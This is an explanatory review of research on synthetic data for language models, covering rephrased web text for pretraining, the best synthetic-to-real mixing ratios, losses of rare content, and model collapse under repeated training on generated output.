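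The researchers tested four small open models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a persona, such as a respondent's age, sex and region, and the model chose one of the survey's answers. Despite the personas, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth model's was close to 1. The researchers also compared the structure of programs written to solve programming problems. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did.

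Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. After about 3,000 survey answers, typical ratios for all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make a ratio worse. The ratio for the model that started near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

The team also proved that the model's C can differ from the target's by at most √D(P‖G), where D is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution P and the model's distribution G. Fine-tuning on real examples reduces this divergence, so with enough of them the model's variety must approach the target's. However, the method needs a few thousand real answers.

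A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. A model that wrote 60% of its reviews about westerns and 10% about dramas would also have a C of 0.46. Losing a rare answer also barely changes the ratio. If 1% of people give an answer that the model never gives, and the model keeps the other answers in proportion, R rises only to about 1.02.

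## Language models pretrained on rewritten web text

Repetition is less of a problem when each request gives the model a different real document to rewrite. Developers use this method, called rephrasing, to make synthetic text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Rephrasing is also the strongest case for using synthetic data at a large scale. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models learn faster, or learn more from a limited supply of real text, when their training data include rewritten web pages. But almost all of these results are averages over ordinary English text, which could hide losses on rare kinds of text.

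### From web page to training document

Rephrasing usually works like this:

1. A program takes a document from a large web collection such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
2. It puts the document into a prompt that asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers.
3. An instruction-tuned model writes the new version, and a simple filter removes obvious failures.
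4. The developers mix the new versions with real web pages in a chosen ratio and train a new model on the mixture.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shop's page for a Porsche cooling part. The original repeats the product's name three times among scraps of menu text. The encyclopedia-style version presents the same facts in three tidy paragraphs. The question-and-answer version is less reliable. Its question is about the cooling area of the standard part, and its answer is "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", but the stock unit is the standard part.

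### What the source document contributes

When a chat model rephrases documents, the sources mostly determine how often each subject comes up, whereas the model's own probabilities determine this when it writes freely. If a share r of the source documents is about some subject, and a rewrite keeps to that subject with probability k, the subject makes up at least r · k of the output.

In the film-review example, preference training with γ = 2 cut westerns from 10% of the reviews to about 2%. Suppose instead that the generator rewrites real reviews, 10% of them about westerns, and keeps the subject 95% of the time. At least 9.5% of the new reviews will be about westerns, even if the generator would rarely choose that subject by itself.

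This works only if k is high, and a prompt doesn't guarantee that. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, sorted 500 web documents into eight clusters by meaning and checked whether each rewrite stayed in its source's cluster. Only 42.2% of rewrites from a small instruction-tuned model did, but the share rose to 99.2% after they trained the model with a reward for faithfulness. The test is coarse, since a rewrite can drop an unusual detail and stay in the same cluster. The trained generator's text also remained somewhat more predictable than real text, so it had not fully kept the rare region.

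Anchoring also protects a document's content much better than its form. In the encyclopedia prompt, Kang asks for "high quality English language as in texts on Wikipedia", whatever the style of the original. A forum post in a regional dialect may keep its subject when rewritten this way, but it will probably lose the dialect.

### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl as real data and generated the synthetic text with Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts unseen text, on English from sources such as Wikipedia, court opinions, film subtitles and research papers.

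The synthetic data included textbooks as well as the two kinds of rephrased text. Mistral used a web page only to draft a ten-chapter outline, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. Most of a textbook's content therefore came from Mistral.

| Synthetic text | Used alone | One third of the mixture | Two thirds of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | no better than web text | same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster, at large data budgets | similar to one third |
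| Textbooks | clearly worse than web text | better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | worse than web text |

The contrast fits the argument for anchoring, but textbooks also differ from web pages in style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the source document. The speed-up applies only to training and excludes the computing needed to write the synthetic text.

For a model of fixed size, the team described the loss after D training tokens as

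L(D) = E + B / D^β,

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β describe how quickly the rest disappears. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41% on average. In a version of the formula that also includes model size, the mixture with one third encyclopedia-style text had the lowest E. This is mild evidence that the advantage will last, but the largest model had only 3 billion parameters. The fits also suggested that larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic text less well.

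### Prompts, generators and repeated templates

Part of the gain in Kang's experiments may come from cleaning up messy pages, and developers can also get cleaner text by choosing better real pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used stronger baselines in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten text and half real pages from FineWeb, a filtered web collection, and compared the models' average scores on 12 English benchmarks.

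Training on only the best FineWeb pages gave a score of 11.82. Replacing half of them with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the score to 13.14, while DCLM, another filtered collection of real pages, scored 13.77 with no synthetic text. Most of the older rephrasing prompts also failed to beat DCLM, but four new ones that turned each page into a more structured format did.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half real |
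|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of frequent questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding real text improved results for every format, mainly by restoring performance on tests of everyday language and common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. Even in mixtures, the structured formats scored below DCLM on HellaSwag, while the table format gained 18.7 points on SQuAD, a test of questions about a passage. Niklaus and colleagues warn that matching the benchmarks' format more closely is not the same as having better data.

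Using a larger model to rewrite the text brought little benefit. With the maths prompt, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). Kang's team found that a Llama 3 generator with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion, though one with 3 billion was worse. Rewriting a page is apparently simple enough that a more capable model stops helping beyond a fairly small size.

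The choice of model family mattered more. Averaged over the four formats, SmolLM2's data scored 16.55, while data from Qwen 3 at the same size scored 14.49. This was surprising because Qwen 3 followed instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites from each, all of Qwen 3's contained a separate problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But SmolLM2's rewrites were far more varied. Its most common opening appeared three times, while 115 of Qwen 3's rewrites began with the same text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:".

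Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse and conclude that diversity matters more than consistent formatting. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the results for image classifiers, but the comparison doesn't isolate diversity. SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, which may have helped in other ways, and most of its advantage came from one benchmark, SQuAD. Across a wider set of outputs, rigid formatting had a fairly weak correlation with benchmark scores (−0.29). A cleaner test would use one generator and vary only how often its templates repeat.

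### How much synthetic text to mix in

The studies disagree about the best share of rephrased text. Kang and colleagues recommend about 30%. This figure is approximate because they tested no shares between 20% and 50% in their detailed search, but every best share they found was below 50%. For textbooks, the best share was often under 5% in small experiments. Niklaus and colleagues got better results than DCLM with any share from 10% to 90%, and the best results with shares between 60% and 80%.

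One likely reason is that the tests differ. Kang's team measured how well models predict ordinary prose, which favours training on real prose, while many of Niklaus's benchmarks consist of questions, which favour training on text that contains questions and answers. The supply of real text matters too, because a rewrite is more useful when the alternative is repeating the same page many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, also measured loss on real web text, but they had only 200 million real tokens and had to repeat them many times. In their best mixtures, 75% to 90% of the training text was synthetic.

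A high ratio of synthetic to real text could make anything that rewriting removes much scarcer in the training data. Suppose 1% of real web text is in some dialect, and the generator turns all of it into standard English. The dialect's share of the training data falls to 0.7% with 30% synthetic text, 0.3% with 70%, and 0.1% with 90%.

### Getting more from a small supply of real text

Yu and Xiong studied what to do when real text runs short. They gave their models about a tenth of the real text that standard scaling rules recommend, and compared simple repetition with a method called SynPro:

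1. Train the language model on the real documents and a first set of rewrites until it stops improving on a separate reference set.
2. Train the generator by reinforcement learning to write text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the language model in its current state.
3. Rewrite all the real documents again, add the new versions to the earlier data, and resume training.

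For a synthetic text x̃, the reward for usefulness is

L(x̃ | M) − L(x̃ | M′),

where M is the current language model and M′ is the same model after some training on the reference set. A text gets a high reward if learning the reference set makes it easier to predict, which suggests that the two teach related things.

Yu and Xiong express the benefit in effective tokens, the amount of distinct real text that would give the same accuracy if the model saw it once. With 0.8 billion real tokens, repeating the text gave 6.6 billion effective tokens and SynPro gave 34.1 billion, 5.2 times as many. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks. The last column shows a model that trained for as long as the SynPro model but never saw the same real text twice.

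| Model and real tokens | Repetition | SynPro | Effective tokens, relative to repetition | Distinct real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 5.2 times | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion parameters, 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 3.7 times | 55.6% |
| 2 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 3.4 times | 57.8% |

Without the reward for faithfulness, the multiplier for the smallest model fell from 5.2 to 2.1. For the model with 1.1 billion parameters, training the generator and producing the synthetic text took 19% of the total compute.

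The individual benchmark results suggest why rewrites of 4 billion tokens appeared, surprisingly, to be better than many times as much fresh text. The largest SynPro model beat the model trained on distinct real text by 5.6 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, but scored 2.6 points lower on HellaSwag and 2.3 points lower on a test of physical common sense. Half of SynPro's method converts documents into tasks such as questions and answers, and its reference set, FLAN, is a collection of tasks written as instructions. Both probably bring the training text closer to the style of some benchmarks. That can't be the whole explanation, because SynPro also achieved a lower loss on real web text than repetition did, 2.771 compared with 2.855 at 1.1 billion parameters.

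Kim and colleagues mainly measured how well their models predicted real web text. They trained models with 300 million parameters, had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 versions of each document, and estimated how much more real text a model without synthetic data would need to reach the same loss. Their baseline was strong because they had already tuned how often to repeat the real text and how to prevent memorisation.

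| Use of the 32 generated passages | Equivalent increase in real text |
|---|---|
| Separate documents, shuffled | 1.48 times |
| Joined end to end, followed by the real document | 1.64 times |
| Inserted into the real document as explanations | 1.80 times |

The team calls the documents produced by the last two methods megadocs. In the third method, a program cuts the real document into equal pieces, and at each cut the generator writes an explanation of how the next part follows from what came before. A joined megadoc averages about 24,000 tokens, roughly six times the model's context window, so it is not obvious why joining helps. The team found that with megadocs, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it began to memorise. With the training settings that suited shuffled rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

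These gains are smaller than SynPro's, but the figures are not directly comparable because one is based on benchmark accuracy and the other on loss. Kim's figures still show that synthetic text can help a model learn the distribution of real web text, even though the rewrites follow a different distribution.

The multipliers include only the text that the new model trained on, not the text that the generator had trained on. Some of the gain could therefore be knowledge passed on from a stronger model, and the argument that a generator fitted to the base data adds no information does not apply. Kim and colleagues respond that the improvement was larger for a student model five times the size, even though a stronger student would be expected to have less to learn from the generator. Yu and Xiong have more direct evidence, because they built a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model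 and the multiplier fell only from 5.2 to 4.8. Outside models still judged that generator's output, and it had also trained on FLAN, so some of the gain could have come from outside knowledge.

### A model that learned only from rewritten Wikipedia

*It's All Training* tests the most extreme ratio, with no real text. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens, which the developers generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages. For each passage, one model wrote about 100 questions, with the difficulty, language, style and type of reader chosen at random. A second model wrote the reasoning and the answer, using the passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply.

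The choice of passages already favoured prominent subjects. The 10,000 most important articles contributed all their sections, while 40,000 others contributed only their introductions.

To test recall, the developers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects from the seed articles, split the answers into single claims and had another model check each claim against Wikipedia. For a SYNTH model with 600 million parameters, the articles supported 41.7% of the claims, compared with 31.6% for Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. The largest SYNTH model reached 46.3%, compared with 33.4% for OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token. This is a gain in efficiency, but the largest SYNTH model's lead over OLMoE came from making more claims that the articles could confirm. Among claims that the articles either confirmed or contradicted,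 both models were right about 82% of the time.

The developers then asked about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were not among the seeds.

| Subjects | Largest SYNTH model declined to answer | Its precision when it answered | OLMoE declined | OLMoE's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the seeds | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| Outside the seeds | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| Outside, and never named in SYNTH | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

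Declining is better than inventing an answer, and SYNTH's examples of refusal seem to have taught the model to decline. But the model still made many mistakes when it did answer. Its attempted answers about subjects outside the seeds contained 960 supported claims, compared with 10,581 in OLMoE's. OLMoE had trained on about 100 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data, but it does show that training on 100 questions per passage deepens knowledge of the passages without broadening it. The developers describe the seeds as a hard ceiling on what the model can know.

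Results also conflict on how good SYNTH is in general. In its developers' tests, SYNTH kept a double-digit lead over real text even when that text was all of English Wikipedia, which contains far more facts than SYNTH's seeds. In Niklaus's comparison, an earlier release of SYNTH scored 10.03, while FineWeb's best pages scored 11.82. Neither ranking should be treated as general, because the developers tested models in a chat format with room for reasoning, which matches SYNTH, while Niklaus's team had models complete short texts, which suits web pages better.

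### Rare facts, minority languages and dialects

None of these five studies tested dialects or reported separate results for a minority language, and four evaluated models only in English. About 20% of SYNTH is in other languages, mostly a few European ones. Its developers used multilingual benchmarks but averaged the scores over all languages. They also say that English seeds shaped the text in every language, so a question in Polish is likely to be about something that English-speaking Wikipedia editors considered important.

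SYNTH's 600-million-parameter model correctly answered 10.0% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and 1.9% of those in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Neither score separates common facts from rare ones. The test on subjects outside the seeds doesn't either, because the developers matched those subjects to the seeds by how many people read their articles. That test measures how the model handles facts that are absent from the training data, not facts that appear there once or twice.

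Average loss hides such damage, as average accuracy does. If loss rose by a full point on a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the test text, the average would rise by 0.001, whereas Kim's shuffled rewrites lowered it by 0.14.

The closest thing to a test of coverage is a word count by Kang and colleagues. Rephrased and textbook text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, and models had a high loss on words that were common in the test data but rare in their training data, such as the Danish "hvor". Every training set had gaps of this kind, including the real text from Common Crawl. Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and the closest match to the test data, yet mixtures with rephrased text still gave a lower average loss. For English as a whole, cleaner text evidently reduced loss more than the missing words increased it. The effect on Danish may differ, and the team could check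 by measuring loss on Danish text for the models it has already trained at different ratios.

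## Language models trained repeatedly on their own output

Developers who rewrite web pages for pretraining normally use a generator's output once. If they instead train each new generator on the previous one's output, small errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) named the result model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion*. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The revised paper includes a theorem about infinitely many generations of models and an experiment that ran for nine, and the two probably involve different mechanisms.

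### Early and late collapse

Shumailov and colleagues call it early model collapse when a generator loses information about the rare regions of the real distribution, and late model collapse when it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variance. For the camera-trap photographs, early collapse would remove the deer while the opossums still looked normal, and late collapse might leave only near-identical opossums.

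They name three sources of error that can compound over generations:

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A dataset of limited size can miss a rare species or contain too many or too few of it by chance.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the generator can't represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to separate peaks for day and night.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the choice of objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

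Shumailov's team considers statistical error the main cause. An expressivity error alone does damage only once, because after one model replaces two peaks with a single curve, the next can copy that curve perfectly. The team's list of causes leaves out the decoding method, which had a large effect in later versions of the experiment.

### How a species disappears for good

In the simplest case, the only error is statistical. A generator counts how often each species appears in its training set, then produces M new pictures, choosing the species for each one randomly and independently according to those frequencies. The next generator does the same with the new pictures. A species with share q is missing from the next dataset with probability (1 − q)^M. Its share is then zero, so no later generator can produce it.

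The *Nature* paper gives the probability of losing a species as 1 − q, which does not depend on the sample size M because it is the chance of losing the species eventually rather than in a single generation. A species that starts with share q has an expected share of q in every later dataset. But the process settles only when one species fills the whole dataset, so each species ends with a share of either 1 or 0. For the expected share to remain q, the species must end at 1 with probability q and at 0 with probability 1 − q. Deer, which appear in 44 of the 13,553 photographs, would eventually vanish with a probability of 99.7%, and a larger M would only delay this.

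The delay can be very long. While a species is rare, each of its pictures leads to an average of one picture in the next dataset, and to none with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. Let f_k be the chance that the line of descendants from one picture has died out by generation k. Then, approximately,

f_k = e^(f_(k−1) − 1), with f_0 = 0.

If the real dataset contains c pictures of the species, all c lines have to die out, which happens with probability f_k^c.

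| Pictures of the species in the real data | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 44 | practically never | 0.05% | 42% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the chance of loss is at most this large, and their simulations came close to the bound. The number of generations before something is lost grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the original data. The deer would have an even chance of surviving about 125 generations, and a species with ten times as many pictures would last about ten times as long.

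Early collapse can begin in the first generation, when species with only one or two pictures are already at risk of being lost. But a neural network doesn't copy frequencies exactly. It may give some probability to a species missing from its training set, which would let the species return, or it may learn a rare species badly and lose it sooner.

### Why the average variance can stay constant while variance collapses

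The theorem in the *Nature* paper is about a series of generators. Each one fits a bell curve to its data by estimating the mean and variance, then draws a fixed number of new points from the curve and passes them to the next generator. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate of it is unbiased, or correct on average.

Suppose each dataset contains 100 points and the variance starts at 1. One generation changes it from v to

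v · χ²/99,

where χ² is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. Its average is 99, so the factor χ²/99 averages exactly 1, and the expected variance after 100 generations is still 1. In a typical run, though, the variance is about 0.36 by then.

A simpler example shows how the variance can usually shrink while its average stays the same. Suppose the variance starts at 1 and, in each generation, is equally likely to rise or fall by half. After two generations, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Three of the four are below 1, but their average is still 1 because the one large result offsets the smaller ones. A rise and a fall don't cancel out, since together they reduce the variance to 0.75.

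With 100 points, the factor is usually close to 1, so the typical variance falls more slowly. The logarithm of the factor averages about −0.0101, which adds up to about −1.01 over 100 generations and gives a typical variance of e^(−1.01), or about 0.36. At that point, about 24% of runs have more variance than they started with, and these runs account for roughly three quarters of the average. After 1,000 generations, the typical variance is about 0.00004 and only about 1% of runs are above their starting point, but the expected variance is still 1.

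The theorem also shows that the expected squared distance between the original curve and the current one grows without limit, because the estimated mean moves at random in steps proportional to the current standard deviation. The steps shrink with the variance, and Suresh and colleagues showed that the mean settles at a finite value in every run. The distance therefore grows without limit only when averaged over runs, because of increasingly rare runs in which the variance became very large.

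Larger samples slow the collapse almost in proportion. After k generations with n points each, the typical variance is about e^(−k/n) of its original value. With 10,000 points per generation instead of 100, the variance would fall by only 1% after 100 generations. The 2023 preprint found that the average distance can stay bounded only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations.

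The theorem assumes that every dataset comes entirely from the newest generator. The published text mistakenly set that generator's share of the data to zero, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed the error in an *Author Correction*.

### Nine generations of OPT-125m

For the language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The procedure was roughly this:

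1. Fine-tune the model on the real articles to get generation 0.
2. Cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and have the model continue each block for another 64, which gives a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
3. Fine-tune a model on the synthetic dataset to get the next generation.
4. Repeat up to generation 9, always taking the prompts from the real articles, and test every generation on real text.

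The team chose each continuation with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best five. They ran the experiment five times in each of two settings. In the first, the models trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and later generations got no real text apart from the prompts. In the second, the models trained for ten epochs, and each new training set included a random 10% of the original data.

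Perplexity on the real test articles was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real text. The results for later generations are less clear, because Shumailov and colleagues' text and graphs seem to conflict. According to the text, training on generated data meant "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If this means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, it contradicts the starting value of 34. The graph for the runs without real data has an axis from 35 to 60, and *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a news summary, gives a perplexity of 53 for generation 9. The 20 to 28 points are therefore probably the increase in perplexity, not the perplexity itself. For the runs with 10% real data, the axis goes only from 32 to 42, and the team calls the damage minor.

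After nine generations, perplexity was 53, clearly worse than the 34 reached by fine-tuning on real text but still much better than the 115 before fine-tuning. On the logarithmic scale that training uses, the nine generations undid a little over a third of the improvement from real text. The models had still learned a good deal about Wikipedia articles from synthetic continuations.

The team also used generation 0 to score the text that later generations wrote. More and more of it consisted of sequences to which generation 0 assigned a very high probability, as one would expect if rare text were disappearing. But the later models produced a growing number of sequences that generation 0 would almost never have written. They had both narrowed their output and introduced errors of their own. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, for example, generation 0 continued with churches, while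 generation 9 moved on to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

### How much of the damage came from beam search

Beam search looks for the most probable text, which differs from typical text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that the most probable long passages are often generic and repetitive. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

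Beam search also fits poorly with the paper's theory. In the species and bell-curve examples, information disappears because each generator draws a finite random sample. Beam search instead returns the same continuation every time for a given model and prompt, and it favours probable text however many prompts there are. A much larger dataset would have kept the deer in the data for longer, but it wouldn't have removed beam search's bias towards probable text.

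Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repeated phrases were to blame by rerunning the experiment with a strong penalty on repetition. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, so suppressing repetition does not fix the problem. The result doesn't rule out beam search as a cause, because the penalty only forced the models to choose less suitable words and didn't make the output representative.

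Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, provide a better test. They ran a similar loop on WikiText-2 with six decoding methods and two small models, the older GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2. In each generation, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on 256-token continuations, again of real prompts. The table gives perplexity on real test text, which at generation 0 was 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2.

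| Decoding method | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 83 | 90 |
| Five-way beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 59 | 15 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 | 49 | 22 |

Replacing beam search with plain sampling removed nearly all of the increase for SmolLM2, and its generation 9 texts were about as varied as human ones. Drayson and colleagues dropped the two methods at the top of the table from their later experiments because the collapse those methods caused was unrealistic.

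Under beam search, SmolLM2's perplexity rose almost sevenfold, but the share of tokens it predicted correctly fell only from 47.9% to 44.0%. Accuracy depends only on the model's top guess, whereas perplexity depends on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The model had probably become far too confident in its top-ranked continuations and given too little probability to the others, so it lost rare text but kept most of its best guesses.

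Plain sampling doubled GPT-2's perplexity, so it is not a general cure. GPT-2's output became more varied than human text and hardly resembled it, nearly the opposite of the narrowing that beam search causes. This is probably because a weaker model spreads more probability over implausible tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example in which each token has a 3% chance of being implausible. A 500-token passage is then almost certain to contain at least one implausible token, and everything after it builds on the mistake. The next model is trained on those passages.

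Lowering the temperature to 0.9 gave GPT-2 its best perplexity, but both models lost about 70% of their diversity score. A small bias repeated in every generation can explain much of this loss. If each generation learned its training data perfectly and then sampled at a temperature of 0.9, nine rounds would raise each original probability to the power (1/0.9)^9, or about 2.6. In the film-review example, westerns would fall from 10% of the reviews to 0.8%, even with no sampling error or mistakes in training.

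### Small models and few generations

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small model, rather than pretraining one. They write that they could easily show model collapse in larger models without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions, so the result for larger models is a prediction. They are more cautious in the preprint than in the *Nature* version, and note there that fine-tuned language models show only early signs of collapse.

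The clear cases of late collapse come from generators simpler than language models. In the preprint, the team repeatedly fitted a mixture of two bell curves to 1,000 samples from the previous fit. The fit was badly distorted within 50 generations and had shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000. A variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits deteriorated faster, and by generation 20 its pictures looked like a blend of all the digits.

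Shumailov's team acknowledges that its theory mostly describes the limit of infinitely many generations, while its experiments cover only a few. Complete collapse may or may not occur in a particular case, though they add that serious divergence can still occur early. The nine generations of OPT-125m therefore support only the conclusion that a small model can lose noticeable performance when nearly all its training text is generated with beam search. They don't show that the loss would continue to total collapse, or how large it would be for a current model trained on sampled text. The setting without real data also replaces the whole dataset each generation, whereas *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* argues that it is more realistic for data to accumulate. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in later analyses too, the severity of collapse depends on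 strong assumptions.

### Image generators and the cost of choosing better pictures

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran similar loops with image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, training a new model from scratch in each generation. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. "MAD" stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name they based on mad cow disease.

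Their main addition was sampling bias, meaning any method that makes individual pictures look better by favouring typical ones. They measure it with a number λ, where 1 means no bias and 0 means producing only the most typical pictures. For the diffusion model, λ is 1 divided by the guidance scale, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a scale of 2, the low setting Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose to preserve variety.

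In the loop with only synthetic data, the effects depended on λ:

| Sampling | Fidelity (precision) | Diversity (recall) | What the pictures looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | fell | fell | Faces gained cross-hatched marks; digits were illegible by generation 10 |
| Bias towards typical pictures | rose | fell faster | Digits stayed realistic but shrank to about one version of each |

FID got worse in both cases. People could easily miss the loss of variety in the biased digits, because the generator receives the digit it should draw as an input. All ten digits therefore survive, and each picture looks fine on its own. Only a comparison of many sevens would reveal that they have become nearly identical.

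Selecting attractive outputs can do far more damage in a few generations than chance does, as a bell curve with a starting variance of 1 illustrates. With this bias, each generator draws its points from a curve with variance λv instead of v, so the expected variance after k generations is λ^k. For λ = 0.8, this is 0.11 after ten generations. Without bias, and with only 100 points per generation, the typical variance after ten generations would still be 0.90. More points reduce the sampling error but leave λ^k unchanged.

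Sampling error may not explain all the losses in the unbiased loops. Alemohammad and colleagues also trained a different kind of network, a normalizing flow, on 10,000 points in two dimensions, and it lost the rare regions within 16 generations without any bias. An ideal estimator of a bell curve would have lost only about 0.2% of the curve's variance in that time. The two shapes aren't directly comparable, but the network's own errors probably caused much of the loss.

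They then kept all 70,000 real faces in every training set, together with the pictures from all earlier generators. This slowed the decline in StyleGAN2's fidelity and diversity but didn't stop it over the six generations they plotted. Adding new real data in each generation worked better. In loops with bell curves and with digits, the error levelled off instead of growing, and its final level didn't depend on how good the first generator had been.

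When each generation had only a little fresh data, a moderate amount of synthetic data improved the fitted bell curves, because it passed on information from real examples used to train earlier generators. Beyond a threshold, more synthetic data made the curves worse. With more fresh data, synthetic data helped only at lower ratios to real data. Stronger sampling bias lowered the threshold, so the more developers favour good-looking outputs, the fewer of them they can safely use to train the next generator. With no bias, synthetic data always seemed to help in these simulations, but Alemohammad's team doubts that generators in practical use ever sample without bias.

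## Whether keeping real data prevents model collapse

Most early experiments on repeated retraining used replacement, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's output. In practice, developers still have the earlier real data when they train a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They added each new batch of synthetic data to the original real data and all earlier batches, and found that error mostly stopped growing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results can be true, because error can stay bounded over many generations even if more data no longer reduces it.

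### Why error grows under replacement but not under accumulation

Gerstgrasser's team proved its result for linear regression. Each real example has an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label

y = x · w* + noise,

where w* is the true relationship and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real examples. It then labels the same T inputs, adding fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

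Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds one of its own from the new noise. These errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the expected squared error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Under accumulation, model i trains on i batches. The newest batch follows the current model's predictions, so on average it leaves the fit where it was. It also makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise has only 1/i of the usual effect. Squaring this gives a total error of

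σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error is never more than 64% above the first model's.

The table applies these formulas with d = 10, T = 100 and σ² = 1. In the third column, each model is again trained only on data from the previous model, but on as many examples as accumulation would provide.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation | Same amount of real data |
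|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.0010 |

Growing datasets prevent most of the damage, but the error still rises with the logarithm of n. Faster growth would keep it bounded. If generation i trained on i² batches from its predecessor, the error would be the same as under accumulation, which fits the finding in Shumailov's preprint that sample sizes must grow faster than linearly. However, generation 100 would then need 10,000 batches instead of 100.

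### Language models, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser's team also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data in this experiment are therefore also synthetic, but they still serve as a fixed target. The table gives the loss on original stories that the models hadn't seen.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
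|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
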